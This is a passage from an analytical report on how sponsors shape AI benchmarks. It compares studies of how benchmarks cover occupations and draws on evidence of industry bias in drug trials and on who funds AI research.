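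The European AI Office works under the AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful models to assess systemic risks. The office's 2025 tender for technical help was worth about €9 million and had separate lots for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and broader risks to society. METR's contract with the office concerns loss of control. The tender is broader than the British institute's remit, but it still covers only harms, so it leaves out purely beneficial capabilities, such as helping hospitals run better.

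In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It concentrates on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and also assesses foreign models. In September 2025 it published a comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones on 19 benchmarks, in which the American models performed better. It had built some of the benchmarks privately with universities and other agencies.

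A government that wants its own industry to win has a motive for outcome bias, even if it sells no model. The American models' lead was unsurprising, since they also led most independent rankings at the time. The choice of tests is more questionable. One test measured how often models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. That is a proper concern for an American agency, but a Chinese institute would have chosen different tests and probably found fault with different models.

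### NIST's face-recognition tests

NIST has been testing another kind of AI, face recognition, for much longer, using photographs that government agencies supply from their own work. A 2019 study of differences between demographic groups used over 18 million images of more than 8 million people: police mugshots, visa photographs, photographs from applications for immigration benefits, and photographs of travellers at the border. A typical task is to decide whether two photographs show the same person, and the correct answer comes from the agencies' records.

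Developers give their software to NIST, which runs it on its own computers. The developers never see the test images, so none of them gains an advantage from having access to them. Most testers of commercial language models cannot keep their questions hidden this way.

The photographs also fit the use, because a border agency can measure how often a program will confuse two travellers by testing it on pictures of travellers taken with the agency's own cameras. The collection, which no university could have assembled by asking for volunteers, was large enough for NIST to compare 189 algorithms across age, sex and country of birth. For many of the algorithms, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common in some groups as in others.

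The same source limits the study's scope. None of the images came from social media or surveillance cameras, so the results give little evidence about police searches for a suspect using a blurred frame of video. NIST tested with images its partner agencies had on file, and people outside those agencies had no comparable way to get their uses tested.

### A coverage bias without a product

Foundations and states skew what evaluations cover, and their own documents show this more plainly than anything a company has published. Coefficient Giving listed its exclusions, METR stated its preference for tasks done in code, and the British government named the subjects its institute would not cover. This openness makes the skew easier to correct for. It also weakens the charge of bias, because a suite built to detect dangerous autonomy covers its stated domain reasonably well. The skew becomes a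 problem when readers use METR's chart to judge how much of the economy AI can take over, a reading METR itself rejects.

Charitable and public money has filled some of the gaps that companies leave. No developer would earn much from advertising that its model can copy itself onto a new server, so without METR and the government institutes the public would probably know less about such abilities. But this money has also paid for more tests of programming, an occupation that companies already test for nearly opposite reasons. Companies fund coding tests because they sell coding tools, while safety funders do so because an AI that can program might automate AI research.

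Neither kind of sponsor supports tasks from teaching, social care or most clerical work to the same degree. The face-recognition tests suggest that public bodies planning to use AI could pay for those tasks. The border agency supplied its photographs because it was going to use the software and would have to deal with its mistakes. A tax office or health service that plans to buy AI is in the same position, and it has files of finished work that could be turned into tasks.

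## How benchmark tasks compare with the work people are paid to do

Coding appears in nearly every case so far, whoever paid for the tests. Two studies from 2026 measured how unevenly benchmarks cover different kinds of work by matching the tasks in dozens of them to O*NET's list of occupations and duties. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) found that 43 benchmarks for AI agents together cover 56.5 per cent of work domains. *A benchmark map of the US economy*, published in October by the data vendor Mercor, puts coverage at about 5 per cent of tasks. The two studies also seem to disagree about whether benchmark makers concentrate on the work that the most money is spent on.

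### Matching 10,000 tasks to jobs

O*NET is organised like a tree. One path runs from the job family "Business and Financial Operations" to accountants, and from there to a single duty, preparing adjusting journal entries. A second tree sorts what people do in any job into 41 work activities, such as "Getting Information" and "Working with Computers", which Wang and colleagues call skills. They define the coverage of a set of benchmark tasks on either tree as:

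coverage = number of different paths the tasks touch ÷ number of paths in the tree

Wang and colleagues chose 43 benchmarks in which an agent acts in some environment, such as a web browser, and at least some of the tasks resemble paid work. The benchmarks include SWE-bench, GDPval and the public part of the Remote Labor Index, and contain 72,342 tasks in total. To save money, the researchers drew tasks from each benchmark in batches of five until new batches added almost nothing to its coverage, which left 10,288 tasks. GPT-5 then labeled each task with every path that applied to it.

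People checked the model's labels on a sample of tasks and agreed with about nine in ten. OpenAI had also matched the same 220 public GDPval tasks to O*NET, which allows a second check. OpenAI counted 26 of the 41 work activities in those tasks, and Wang and colleagues counted 24.

A labeling error rate of one in ten hardly matters for a large job family but matters a lot for a small one. The sample received 19,179 job-family labels (a task can have several), of which about 60 were for legal work. At that error rate, about 1,900 labels would be wrong, and if a few dozen of those wrongly added tasks to legal work or left them out, its share would change greatly.

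### Coding against management and office work

Wang and colleagues sampled at most 300 tasks from each benchmark, so WorkArena, with 16,833 tasks, counts the same as SWE-bench, with 2,294. Their measure of "benchmarking effort" is therefore closer to a count of benchmarks than a count of tasks. It doesn't account for money or how often developers quote a result.

Computer and mathematical work comes far ahead on this measure. *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives the values in the study's main chart for three job families. The last column, which divides labels by wages, shows how uneven the effort is:

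| Job family | Benchmark labels | US workers | Total wages | Labels per $1 billion of wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 8,622 | 5.2 million | $564 billion | 15.3 |
| Office and administrative support | 3,186 | 18.2 million | $870 billion | 3.7 |
| Management | 676 | 11.0 million | $1,326 billion | 0.5 |

Computing has 45 per cent of all labels, and 30 times as many per dollar of wages as management. The eight software engineering benchmarks supplied only about a quarter of the sampled tasks, so GPT-5 must also have labelled many tests of web browsing or office software as computing. Some of the concentration may come from the labelling, since anything an agent does on a computer can look like computer work.

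Wang and colleagues give management 1.4 per cent of the labels, legal work 0.3 per cent, and architecture and engineering 0.7 per cent. Their chart shows 676 labels for management, which would be 3.5 per cent, so one of the two figures is wrong. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Major occupational groups as a percentage of total employment, May 2025* (2026) puts legal occupations at 0.8 per cent of American jobs and architecture and engineering at 1.7 per cent, so both get about 40 per cent of the labels that their share of jobs would give them. Management, with 7.2 per cent of jobs, gets either about a fifth or about half of the labels its share would give it, depending on which figure is right.

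Wang and colleagues also say that computer and mathematical work accounts for 7.6 per cent of US employment, and their project page, *AI Agents for Human Work*, puts the other 92.4 per cent elsewhere. The official share was 3.4 per cent in both 2024 and 2025, which fits the 5.2 million workers shown in the study's own chart. For 5.2 million to be 7.6 per cent, the total workforce would have to be only 68 million, so the study may have left out physical work. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) cites the same study as finding that computing receives 39.7 per cent of benchmarking effort and accounts for 3.5 per cent of jobs. If the 7.6 per cent figure is a mistake, it makes the imbalance look smaller than it is. Using the official figure, computing's share of the labels is about 13 times its share of jobs, rather than six times.

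The strongest part of the complaint in Wang and colleagues is that the neglected job families do most of their work on computers. They put the digital share at 88 per cent for management, 71 per cent for architecture and engineering, and 70 per cent for legal work. But they got these figures by asking a model to label each duty either digital or physical, and some duties are neither, such as supervising legal assistants, which O*NET lists under lawyers. Managers spend much of the day talking to people. If the model labelled those conversations digital, the share of a manager's job that benchmark makers could test by giving an agent a computer is much less than 88 per cent.

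Benchmark tasks cluster in "Getting Information" and "Working with Computers", and very few involve "Interacting with Others". The Decoder's *AI agent benchmarks obsess over coding* reports 6,840 labels for working with computers and none for guiding and motivating subordinates. Neither of the two most-tested activities is rare in working life. Wang and colleagues say these two activities make up less than 5 per cent of employment, but their own figures of 3.1 and 2.4 per cent add up to 5.5, and the average share across all 41 activities is 2.4. The problem is that many other activities have no tests.

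### Mercor's 90 per cent

Mercor started with a shorter list of 29 benchmarks. Each had to consist of tasks for an agent to carry out rather than questions to answer, resemble work that businesses ask people to do, and be one on which the leading models had not come close to full marks. Mercor also limited the number of benchmarks per job family because software engineering and research would otherwise have dominated the list. As in the earlier study, a language model tagged each benchmark prompt with all the O*NET duties it matched. Mercor compared the tags with those of human experts, but only on APEX, its own set of benchmarks.

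A duty counts as covered if at least five prompts match it, and an occupation counts if at least one of its duties does. By this rule the benchmarks cover 924 of 18,797 duties and 208 of 923 occupations. That is between four and five duties per covered occupation, when O*NET lists about 20 for the average one. Coverage varies widely between job families:

| Job family | Occupations covered | Share |
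|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| Legal | 5 of 7 | 71% |
| Business and financial | 33 of 48 | 69% |
| Office and administrative | 21 of 51 | 41% |
| Management | 21 of 56 | 38% |
| Education and library | 9 of 62 | 15% |
| Healthcare practitioners | 12 of 89 | 13% |

Mercor's most quoted result is that Americans spend 90 per cent of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage. O*NET doesn't record how long people spend on each duty, so Mercor calculated the hours using estimates from *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026).

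O*NET records how often workers perform each duty. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge, for pairs of duties within an occupation, which takes longer each time it is performed. They then used a program to find durations that fit both the ranking and a seven-hour working day. Many sets of durations can fit, so the program picks the one with the widest gap between the longest duty and the shortest. For example, if a hypothetical clerk answers 20 calls a day and writes one report, and the only other constraint is that a report takes longer than a call, the program assigns all seven hours to the report and none to the calls.

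Real occupations have more duties, and the program has to keep a minimum distance between them, so such absurdities are more limited. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues searched for other solutions that fit the same facts, and the most different ones they found differed by about an hour and a half on average, measured across all of an occupation's duties. They also asked 10 or 11 workers in each of five occupations to rank their own duties. The program's rankings agreed with the workers' about as well as individual workers agreed with their group. But all five were office occupations, and the workers didn't say how many hours each duty takes.

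The method tends to assign more time to long pieces of analysis and less to quick transactions. It assigns 89 per cent of an actuary's time to duties highly exposed to AI, though these make up only 37 per cent of the listed duties. Benchmarks also favour long pieces of analysis, so the method probably overstates the hours that benchmarks cover. Even if the true figure were 20 per cent instead of 10, four-fifths of working time would still have little or no coverage.

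More importantly, the 90 per cent includes driving, cooking and building, which nobody would expect a test of office software to cover. Seven mainly manual job families (food preparation, transport, production, construction, repair, cleaning and farming) account for 34 per cent of American jobs, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. If working hours are distributed like jobs and none of the covered hours fall in these families, benchmarks cover 10 of the remaining 66 hours in every hundred, or 15 per cent. That is still low, but it is a better figure for the work that today's agents could attempt.

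### What Mercor gains from a gap

As a data vendor, Mercor can treat any paid work that benchmarks don't cover as a chance to sell training data or a new test. Mercor's paper *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* offers ready-made datasets with more than 50,000 tasks in over 30 domains, built by the same network of experts that writes the company's benchmarks.

Several of its choices lower the coverage figure. It used 29 benchmarks, although two public indices alone listed 106 that October. It left out tests that models have nearly mastered, which removes the duties AI does best. Requiring five matching prompts before a duty counts also understates what broad benchmarks cover. GDPval's public set, for example, has five tasks per occupation, so a duty would have to appear in all five to count, unless prompts written for other occupations or benchmarks also matched it.

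Mercor discloses most of this. It calls the results provisional and says that an incomplete list must bias coverage downwards by an amount that is hard to bound. The map lets users count a duty as covered after a single prompt. The stricter rule is also technically justified because it keeps one stray label from making an untested duty count as tested, the problem that weakens the legal figures in the earlier study.

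The analysis counts both public and hidden tasks for Mercor's own APEX, because Mercor has access to them, but only public tasks for other benchmarks. Including the hidden tasks raises total coverage, but it also makes APEX look broader than a rival that keeps most of its tasks private.

The best reason to believe the gap exists is that academic researchers with nothing to sell also found it. Their study's lead author, Zora Wang, has a Google fellowship and helped build TheAgentCompany, a benchmark she and her coauthors praise for its realism. Mercor's business gives it a reason to exaggerate how much work lacks tests, but neither of Wang's connections gives her or her coauthors such a reason.

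### Why coverage can be both 56.5 and 5 per cent

The 56.5 per cent coverage reported by Wang and colleagues is a share of the 23 job families at the top of their tree of computer-based work. Readers would assume it is a share of the 5,806 single duties at the bottom, because the paper defines coverage in terms of paths. But every domain figure in the results table is a multiple of 1/23: SWE-bench's 13.0 per cent is 3 of 23, GDPval's 47.8 is 11 of 23, and the total of 56.5 is 13 of 23. The benchmarks therefore have at least one task in 13 job families, but the figure does not measure how many occupations or duties they cover within those families.

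The skill figures are also fractions of the 41 work activities, and the total of 85.4 per cent is 35 of 41. The figures in three of the 43 rows match fractions of nine instead, probably because Wang and colleagues counted those rows by the nine broader groups into which O*NET sorts the activities.

A new benchmark whose only task was drafting a lease could correctly be described as covering 4 per cent of job families (1 of 23), 0.1 per cent of occupations (1 of 923) or 0.005 per cent of duties (1 of 18,797).

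Mercor's data can also be counted by job family, as the academics' data is. Of the 22 families Mercor lists, 16, or 73 per cent, have at least one covered occupation. (The family missing from its list is presumably the military.) By this measure Mercor, a vendor with an interest in finding gaps, reports more coverage than the academics, despite using fewer benchmarks and a stricter rule. The cap on benchmarks per family probably explains this, because it made room for tests from neglected fields.

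The number of work activities that benchmarks are found to cover depends heavily on how they are labelled. In a third count, *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (Hudson, 2026) matched 452 public benchmarks to the same 41 work activities. Hudson works for the Commonwealth Bank of Australia and wanted a way to choose models for banking. Hudson had ten times as many benchmarks as the academics but found coverage of only 24 activities, none of them physical or managerial. Hudson assigned each benchmark as a whole to the activities it mainly measures, while the academics had used GPT-5 to label each task with everything it involved. They had also added two benchmarks of physical work.

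| What the study counts | Covered | Share | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work activities | 35 of 41 | 85% | Wang and colleagues |
| Work activities | 24 of 41 | 59% | Hudson |
| Job families | 16 of 22 | 73% | Mercor |
| Job families | 13 of 23 | 57% | Wang and colleagues |
| Occupations | 208 of 923 | 23% | Mercor |
| Working hours | | about 10% | Mercor |
| Single duties | 924 of 18,797 | 5% | Mercor |

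Journalists have confused these units. *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work* explains that there are 5,806 work activities, then reports that the benchmarks cover 56.5 per cent of "work activities". Someone who read only that article would think AI agents had been tested on more than half of all computer work.

Even the strictest figure in the table counts a duty as tested if five prompts cover it, whether or not they resemble the job. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They concluded that the benchmarks' tasks are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could do a whole job.

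### Whether coverage follows economic value

Wang and colleagues conclude that benchmarking effort follows "methodological convenience" more than employment or economic value, meaning that benchmark makers favour work with clear instructions and results a program can check. Mercor concludes that the AI community is "focusing on the largest labor markets first". Both can be right only if they are describing different things.

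Mercor's evidence is a logistic regression, which estimates how the chance of a yes-or-no outcome depends on other quantities. The outcome here is whether benchmarks cover a duty:

P(covered) = σ(a + b × exposed + c × log(wage bill))

As in METR's formula, σ turns any number into a probability. "Exposed" is 1 if an earlier study by Eloundou and colleagues judged that a language model could save a worker substantial time on the duty, and 0 if not. The wage bill covers the whole occupation. Mercor found that c is positive, so if two duties are equally exposed to AI, the one from an occupation with a wage bill of $50 billion is more likely to have tests than the one from an occupation with a wage bill of $500 million. For example, lawyers' exposed duties have heavy coverage, while those of legal secretaries and court clerks have almost none.

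The two analyses differ first in what they measure. Mercor checks whether a duty has at least five prompts, while the academics count the labels in each job family. Another 10,000 coding tasks about duties that already have five prompts would increase the imbalance the academics found but leave Mercor's results unchanged.

The samples differ too. Mercor's cap removed much of the surplus of coding benchmarks before the analysis began, and that surplus is the academics' main evidence that convenience shapes benchmarks. Mercor also chose its benchmarks partly for economic relevance, which made it likely to find that benchmarks cover valuable work. For example, OpenAI picked GDPval's occupations by wage bill, so any list that includes such a benchmark has some of the slope built in.

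Unlike Mercor, which compares duties that a language model could help with, the academics don't control for exposure. They compare totals for whole families, so management's large wage bill counts against the benchmarks even though much of a manager's work is persuading and supervising people. But Mercor's regression leaves out how easily a program can check the result, which the academics think matters most. The academics didn't measure this either. They infer that convenience matters because coding leads and management lags, but sales of coding tools could also produce that pattern.

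The two findings are compatible. Most benchmark tasks are still about coding, partly because coding tasks are easy to check. When benchmark makers do move to other work, they seem to go to large, well-paid professions before small and middling ones. Mercor's choice of banking, law and consulting for APEX fits this pattern, as does the case of lawyers and legal secretaries. The evidence would be stronger if the pattern held across a full, uncapped list of benchmarks, with each duty rated for how easily software can grade it.

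### A benchmark that priced itself

Some benchmark makers now do this matching themselves. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), from the research group XLANG Lab, contains 108 long computer tasks, such as claiming travel expenses by combining emailed receipts, bank records and a policy document. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. The best agent in the paper, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6 per cent of the tasks.

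XLANG Lab used a program to assign each task to an occupation family based on keywords and typical applications. GPT-5.5 helped write the matching rules. The lab then used each family's wage bill as a stand-in for its contribution to GDP. Document preparation had the largest share of the total value at 23.8 per cent, followed by software and databases at 17.8 per cent and finance and operations analysis at 16.3 per cent.

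This distribution looks much closer to the economy than the academics' chart does, but about 90 per cent of the tasks came from a small group of in-house annotators, who learned each field from YouTube tutorials, official manuals and their own experiments with the software. They also took ideas from Reddit discussions and their own work experience. XLANG Lab also interviewed professionals, which produced good tasks but cost too much to do often, and sent out questionnaires, which produced few usable tasks.

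The economic labels were added after the tasks had been chosen. When the same tasks are sorted by subject, over 40 per cent belong to research and education or creative production, which is roughly what one would expect from a university laboratory's interests. Multiplying by wage bills makes the benchmark look more like office work because office job families have large payrolls, but it adds no office tasks. In GDPval, by contrast, wage figures shaped the choice of work from the start.

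### Which kind of demand to compare with

Benchmarks over-test coding relative to its share of wages and jobs, but they have the amount about right if demand means what customers do with agents today. The Decoder cites an Anthropic analysis in which software development made up nearly half of agents' tool calls (the steps in which an agent runs a command or uses a program) through the company's public API. Computing has a similar share of the benchmark labels, at 45 per cent.

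Usage is a poor guide to which kinds of work benchmarks are missing. People use agents where they work well, and they work well there partly because developers had tests and training tasks in that field. A field with no benchmarks may see little use for years, and that low usage will then look like a reason not to build benchmarks for it.

Usage data also depends on whose customers it describes. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) matched about 789,000 public chatbot conversations to O*NET and found that only 0.4 per cent of occupations use AI for at least three-quarters of their tasks. An earlier estimate from Claude conversations was 4 per cent. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) examined instructions for agents that people write and publish on GitHub, a website for programmers. Most came from technically sophisticated early adopters, but the instructions touched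 nearly the full range of occupations.

Workers are relying on AI for many duties in which no public test on Mercor's list measures its performance. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic's index for January 2026 recorded Claude use in 17.2 per cent of O*NET duties, over three times the share that Mercor counts as covered. The ratio is rough because the two figures use different thresholds and different editions of O*NET.

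Workers also use models for less than the models could already do. Wan and colleagues simulated workers doing their duties with a chatbot's help. Of the duties where the simulation predicted large time savings, 79 per cent had low Claude use. Apart from physical work, privacy and proprietary software were the main obstacles they found to saving more time. OpenAI excluded tasks involving personal data or proprietary software from GDPval, so the same obstacles limit both adoption and testing.

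Some of these measures share a source, so they are not independent of one another. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) points out that one of Anthropic's usage measures incorporates the exposure ratings of Eloundou and colleagues, so a duty they rated as unexposed cannot count as used, even if people use Claude for it. Mercor's regression relies on exposure tags from the same source. If benchmark coverage, exposure and this measure of usage were found to agree, part of the agreement would come from the shared ratings.

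JobBench chose its tasks based on workers' wishes, and this led it away from coding altogether, since software developers did not make its list.

The right measure depends on who is using it. An investor estimating how much payroll AI could replace should weight tasks by wages, and a company choosing an agent should look at its own usage. A government that wants to know how many people AI will affect should use the number of workers and the hours they spend on each duty. Weighting by wages would count a general manager several times as much as a care worker, and weighting by usage would leave out people whose employers have not yet bought AI tools. Judged by workers and hours, the gaps in benchmark coverage that matter most are in office support, education and health care. These fields have about 29 per cent of American jobs, counting health care support staff, and current agents could do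 much of the desk work in them.

### Whether sponsors caused the gaps

Neither study can answer this, because neither analysis includes who paid for each benchmark. The results in Wang and colleagues do allow a crude comparison for a few benchmarks whose makers are known:

| Benchmark | Maker | Job families, of 23 | Work activities, of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | OpenAI | 11 | 24 |
| TheAgentCompany | Academics | 7 | 23 |
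| SWE-bench | Academics | 3 | 7 |
| SWE-Lancer | OpenAI | 2 | 5 |

OpenAI made the broadest of the 43 benchmarks and one of the narrowest, and academics also made both broad and narrow ones. In this small group, a benchmark's purpose explains its breadth much better than the type of sponsor does. But the sponsor decides that purpose, so the comparison doesn't rule out sponsor influence. It only counts against the idea that company funding always produces narrow benchmarks.

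To isolate a sponsor's effect, researchers would have to compare benchmarks that come from the same year and use the same kind of grading but have different funders, or follow one benchmark before and after a new funder arrives. They could start with Mercor's 29 benchmarks, since somebody could find the funder of each in a few days and add it to the regression. This would still miss the private tasks. The academics saw 9 of the Remote Labor Index's 240 projects and 220 of GDPval's 1,320 tasks, and neither study includes the tasks developers commission for their own use.

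Some evidence suggests that the gaps do little to help any one developer's model. Wan and colleagues used AI-written prompts to extend testing to all 2,087 of O*NET's detailed work activities. They ranked ten models on 20 activities that real chatbot conversations covered well and on 20 that those conversations did not, and the two sets of rankings were similar, with an average correlation of 0.86. If that holds more widely, the gaps affect which work is tested but have little effect on how models rank. This was a weak test, however, because an AI judge marked all the answers, which could make the rankings look alike if it favored one model's style throughout, and because the ten models did not include the most expensive ones, whose order buyers care about most.

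## What drug trials and economic models show about sponsor influence

Medical researchers have much better records of who paid for a study than AI researchers have for benchmarks. Most clinical trial reports declare their funding, as *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* notes, and since the mid-1990s researchers have published hundreds of studies of how industry funding affects trials.

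### The Cochrane review

Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, examined whether studies of drugs and medical devices favoured the product more often when its maker paid for them. Its review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), pools 75 papers on this question, which together compared more than 8,000 trials.

| Finding | Papers pooled | Risk ratio, company-sponsored against other studies | 95% confidence interval |
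|---|---|---|---|
| Results on efficacy favour the product | 25 | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 29 | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 4 | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 13 | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 6 | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

A risk ratio of 1.27 means that favourable results were 27 per cent more common in company-sponsored studies. If half of the other studies favoured a product, about 64 per cent of the sponsored ones would. Cochrane rates the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy and low for conclusions. The four papers on harms are too few to show anything.

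Poor methods do not explain the difference. Sponsored studies did as well as others on the standard checks, such as how they assigned patients to treatments and how many patients they lost track of. They did better on blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who gets which drug. Cochrane therefore concludes that there is an industry bias the usual quality checklists do not detect.

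### Whose drug wins

Company-funded trials may also succeed more often because companies pay for trials of drugs they have good reason to believe in. Trials in which different companies compared the same two drugs can help test this explanation. Heres and colleagues (2006), in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, collected trials that compared newer antipsychotics with each other. They masked the drugs' names and doses in 30 abstracts of company-funded trials and had two doctors judge which drug came out ahead. The sponsor's drug came out ahead in 27. Trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions depending on who paid, and those conclusions cannot both be right.

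Heres and colleagues then read the full reports for possible causes. Some competitors' trials allowed risperidone doses of up to 12 milligrams a day, although studies from the mid-1990s had put the best range at 4 to 8 and linked higher doses to more side effects. Other trials capped olanzapine at 15 milligrams, below its most effective dose of 20. Some reports described favourable results in detail and gave unfavourable ones a sentence at the end. Heres and colleagues call their explanations speculative and say most of the problems were subtle and did not look like attempts to mislead.

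*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) used a larger set of psychiatric trials to separate the possible causes. Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor did better than Eli Lilly's Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth paid for, but in only one of the three with other funding. Across all the drugs in the data, a drug looked 49 per cent more effective when its maker sponsored the trial than when it was tested against the same drugs without that sponsorship.

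Most of this gap arose because trials in which the sponsor's drug did well were more likely to be published. The gap shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials. Oostrom found no sign that sponsors gained from the trials' length, doses or choice of patients. This counts against the explanation based on doses, though averages can omit details that Heres and colleagues found by reading the reports, such as how quickly doctors raised the dose. The sponsorship effect was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance, which makes missing results easier to notice.

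Newer evidence is mixed. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 company-sponsored trials. Results favoured the sponsor's treatment in 92 per cent of those with only industry funding and 80 per cent of those with mixed funding. But doctors are more likely to cite a trial of a treatment that works, so a sample of the most cited trials will contain too many successes. *Are the results of open randomised controlled trials comparing antipsychotic drugs in schizophrenia biased?* found no average advantage for sponsored drugs in how many patients stopped treatment for any reason. That study was designed to compare blinded with unblinded trials, so it is a weaker test of sponsorship than Oostrom's.

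### How sponsors choose the questions

Sponsors can also influence which studies are done. A review led by Alice Fabbri, summarised by the University of Sydney (2018), found 36 articles on how companies affect research agendas in various fields. Nineteen compared research topics by funder and showed that companies favour products and activities they can sell. Seven examined internal company documents and found strategies for steering whole fields towards topics that supported the companies' legal and policy positions. The other ten asked researchers about funding, which they generally knew could affect their priorities.

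*The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a study by Fabbri and colleagues in which 40 per cent of the projects sponsored by the food industry concerned lack of exercise and 10 per cent concerned highly processed food. Each project could be sound, yet someone who read only this research would think exercise mattered far more to obesity than diet. The article also cites a 2006 overview of drug trials, in which most company-funded trials compared the drug with a placebo, another of the company's own drugs, or a different dose of the same drug. The companies thereby avoided finding out whether a competitor's product was better.

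### What carries over to benchmarks

The Cochrane reviewers list several ways in which a sponsor can affect a study, from the framing of the question to the wording of the conclusions, according to Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017). Five of them have counterparts in AI evaluation:

| Route | In drug trials | In AI benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
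| Framing the question | Comparing a drug with a placebo, not a competitor | Testing another kind of coding, not clerical work |
| Design | Giving the competing drug at an unsuitable dose | Running a competing model in a weaker harness |
| Analysis | Reporting whichever analysis shows a significant difference | Using a judge whose taste matches one model's style, as in Bansal and Maini's experiment |
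| Selective reporting | Leaving failed trials unpublished | Testing 27 private variants on Arena and hiding the scores |
| Spin | Conclusions more favourable than the results | "100 times faster", counting only the model's running time |

Selective reporting is probably the closest parallel to AI evaluation. It accounts for most of the sponsorship effect in Oostrom's data, and an AI developer can do it easily by quoting only the benchmarks on which its new model did well. Cochrane's finding about checklists also applies to AI benchmarks. A benchmark could meet every *BetterBench* criterion for design, implementation and maintenance and still test only what its sponsor sells.

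The size of the sponsorship effect in drug trials does not carry over to AI benchmarks. A late-stage drug trial costs $35 million on average, so competitors rarely repeat one, whereas anyone with a modest budget can rerun a public benchmark on every new model. This makes outcome bias harder to hide, at least when the tasks are public. OpenAI released SWE-Lancer and GDPval with an Anthropic model in first place, while sponsors of the antipsychotic trials rarely reported that a competitor's drug did best. But two benchmarks are far too few to compare with thousands of trials, and OpenAI may have had others that it never published.

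Repeating a test does not correct coverage bias, however. Ten independent laboratories could confirm every score on a coding benchmark without learning how well a model performs nursing tasks. The medical evidence on research agendas therefore applies most directly to AI, although most of it describes patterns and cannot prove that funding caused them.

Benchmarks also differ from drug trials in that an AI developer can train its next model to do better on whatever the benchmark measures, while a drug company cannot change a molecule after seeing the trial's design. A sponsor who chooses the tasks may therefore influence what AI becomes good at, as well as what the public knows about it.

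### Who supplies and funds AI research

AI research has no equivalent of the Cochrane review, but several studies have counted who makes its datasets and who pays for its papers. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) examined 43,140 uses of datasets in machine-learning papers and found that datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half. They also calculated a Gini coefficient, the measure of inequality that economists use for incomes. It is 0 if papers use every institution's datasets equally and 1 if they use only one institution's. It had risen above 0.80, compared with about 0.41 for incomes in the United States.

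The twelve institutions include universities as well as companies, so this is evidence of concentration, not of commercial control. Koch and colleagues assigned each dataset to its last author's employer, which may not have paid for it. They looked at funding only for face recognition, where companies, the US military or the Chinese government were the sole funders of four of the eight leading datasets, which together made up about a third of all uses. One of the four, MS-Celeb-1M, was later withdrawn in a dispute over privacy.

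These figures are dated. They end in mid-2021, before ChatGPT, and the trend towards using fewer datasets was weakest in language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) reports that papers on datasets and benchmarks rose from 10 per cent of AI conference papers in 2022 to 18 per cent in 2025. It also reports that the use of three established tests, MATH, MMLU and GSM8K, has risen sharply since 2023, so researchers still rely on a few familiar benchmarks even though more are available.

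Funding statements are more direct evidence of company funding. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues searched the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences. The share that acknowledged company funding rose from 4 per cent in 2016 to 11 per cent in 2020, then fell to 9 per cent in 2022, the last year of the data. Public bodies and non-profits funded about half of the papers from 2018 to 2022. The company share is a minimum because it counts only funding that authors declared.

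Language processing accounted for 31 per cent of the company-funded papers and computer vision for 27 per cent, close to their shares of all papers at these conferences (about 28 and 27 per cent). Company funding was spread across the study's five broad fields much as the research was. Companies could still favour commercial topics within each field, which such broad categories would not reveal. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites several studies that found a "narrowing of AI research" as companies' share of it grew, but this does not show that one trend caused the other.

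Company-funded papers also had disproportionate influence. Gnewuch and colleagues classed 12 per cent of them as highly cited, compared with 4 per cent of papers with other funding and 2 per cent of those with none. This may be because companies fund better research, or have the computing power for studies that others want to build on.

### How a benchmark's weights steer a developer

If developers train their models to do well on benchmarks, the choice of tasks has costs that a count of papers cannot show. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, set out a mathematical model of this. A designer publishes a benchmark, and a lab decides how much to spend on improving its AI. The model has these parts:

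| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a | The lab's effort on each activity, such as pretraining or fine-tuning |
| A | How much each activity raises performance on each item |
| C | How costly effort is; the total cost is ½a′Ca |
| y | The score on each item, equal to Aa plus random noise |
| Σ | The size of the noise, and how far it moves items together |
| v | The weight of each item in the published score, v′y |
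| w | The value to society of better performance on each item |
| r | How much the lab dislikes risk |

Single letters such as v stand for lists of numbers, except r, which is one number, and A, C and Σ, which are tables of numbers. The mark ′ swaps rows and columns, so v′y is the sum of each score times its weight. The mathematics is the same whether an item is a single question or a whole field, such as coding.

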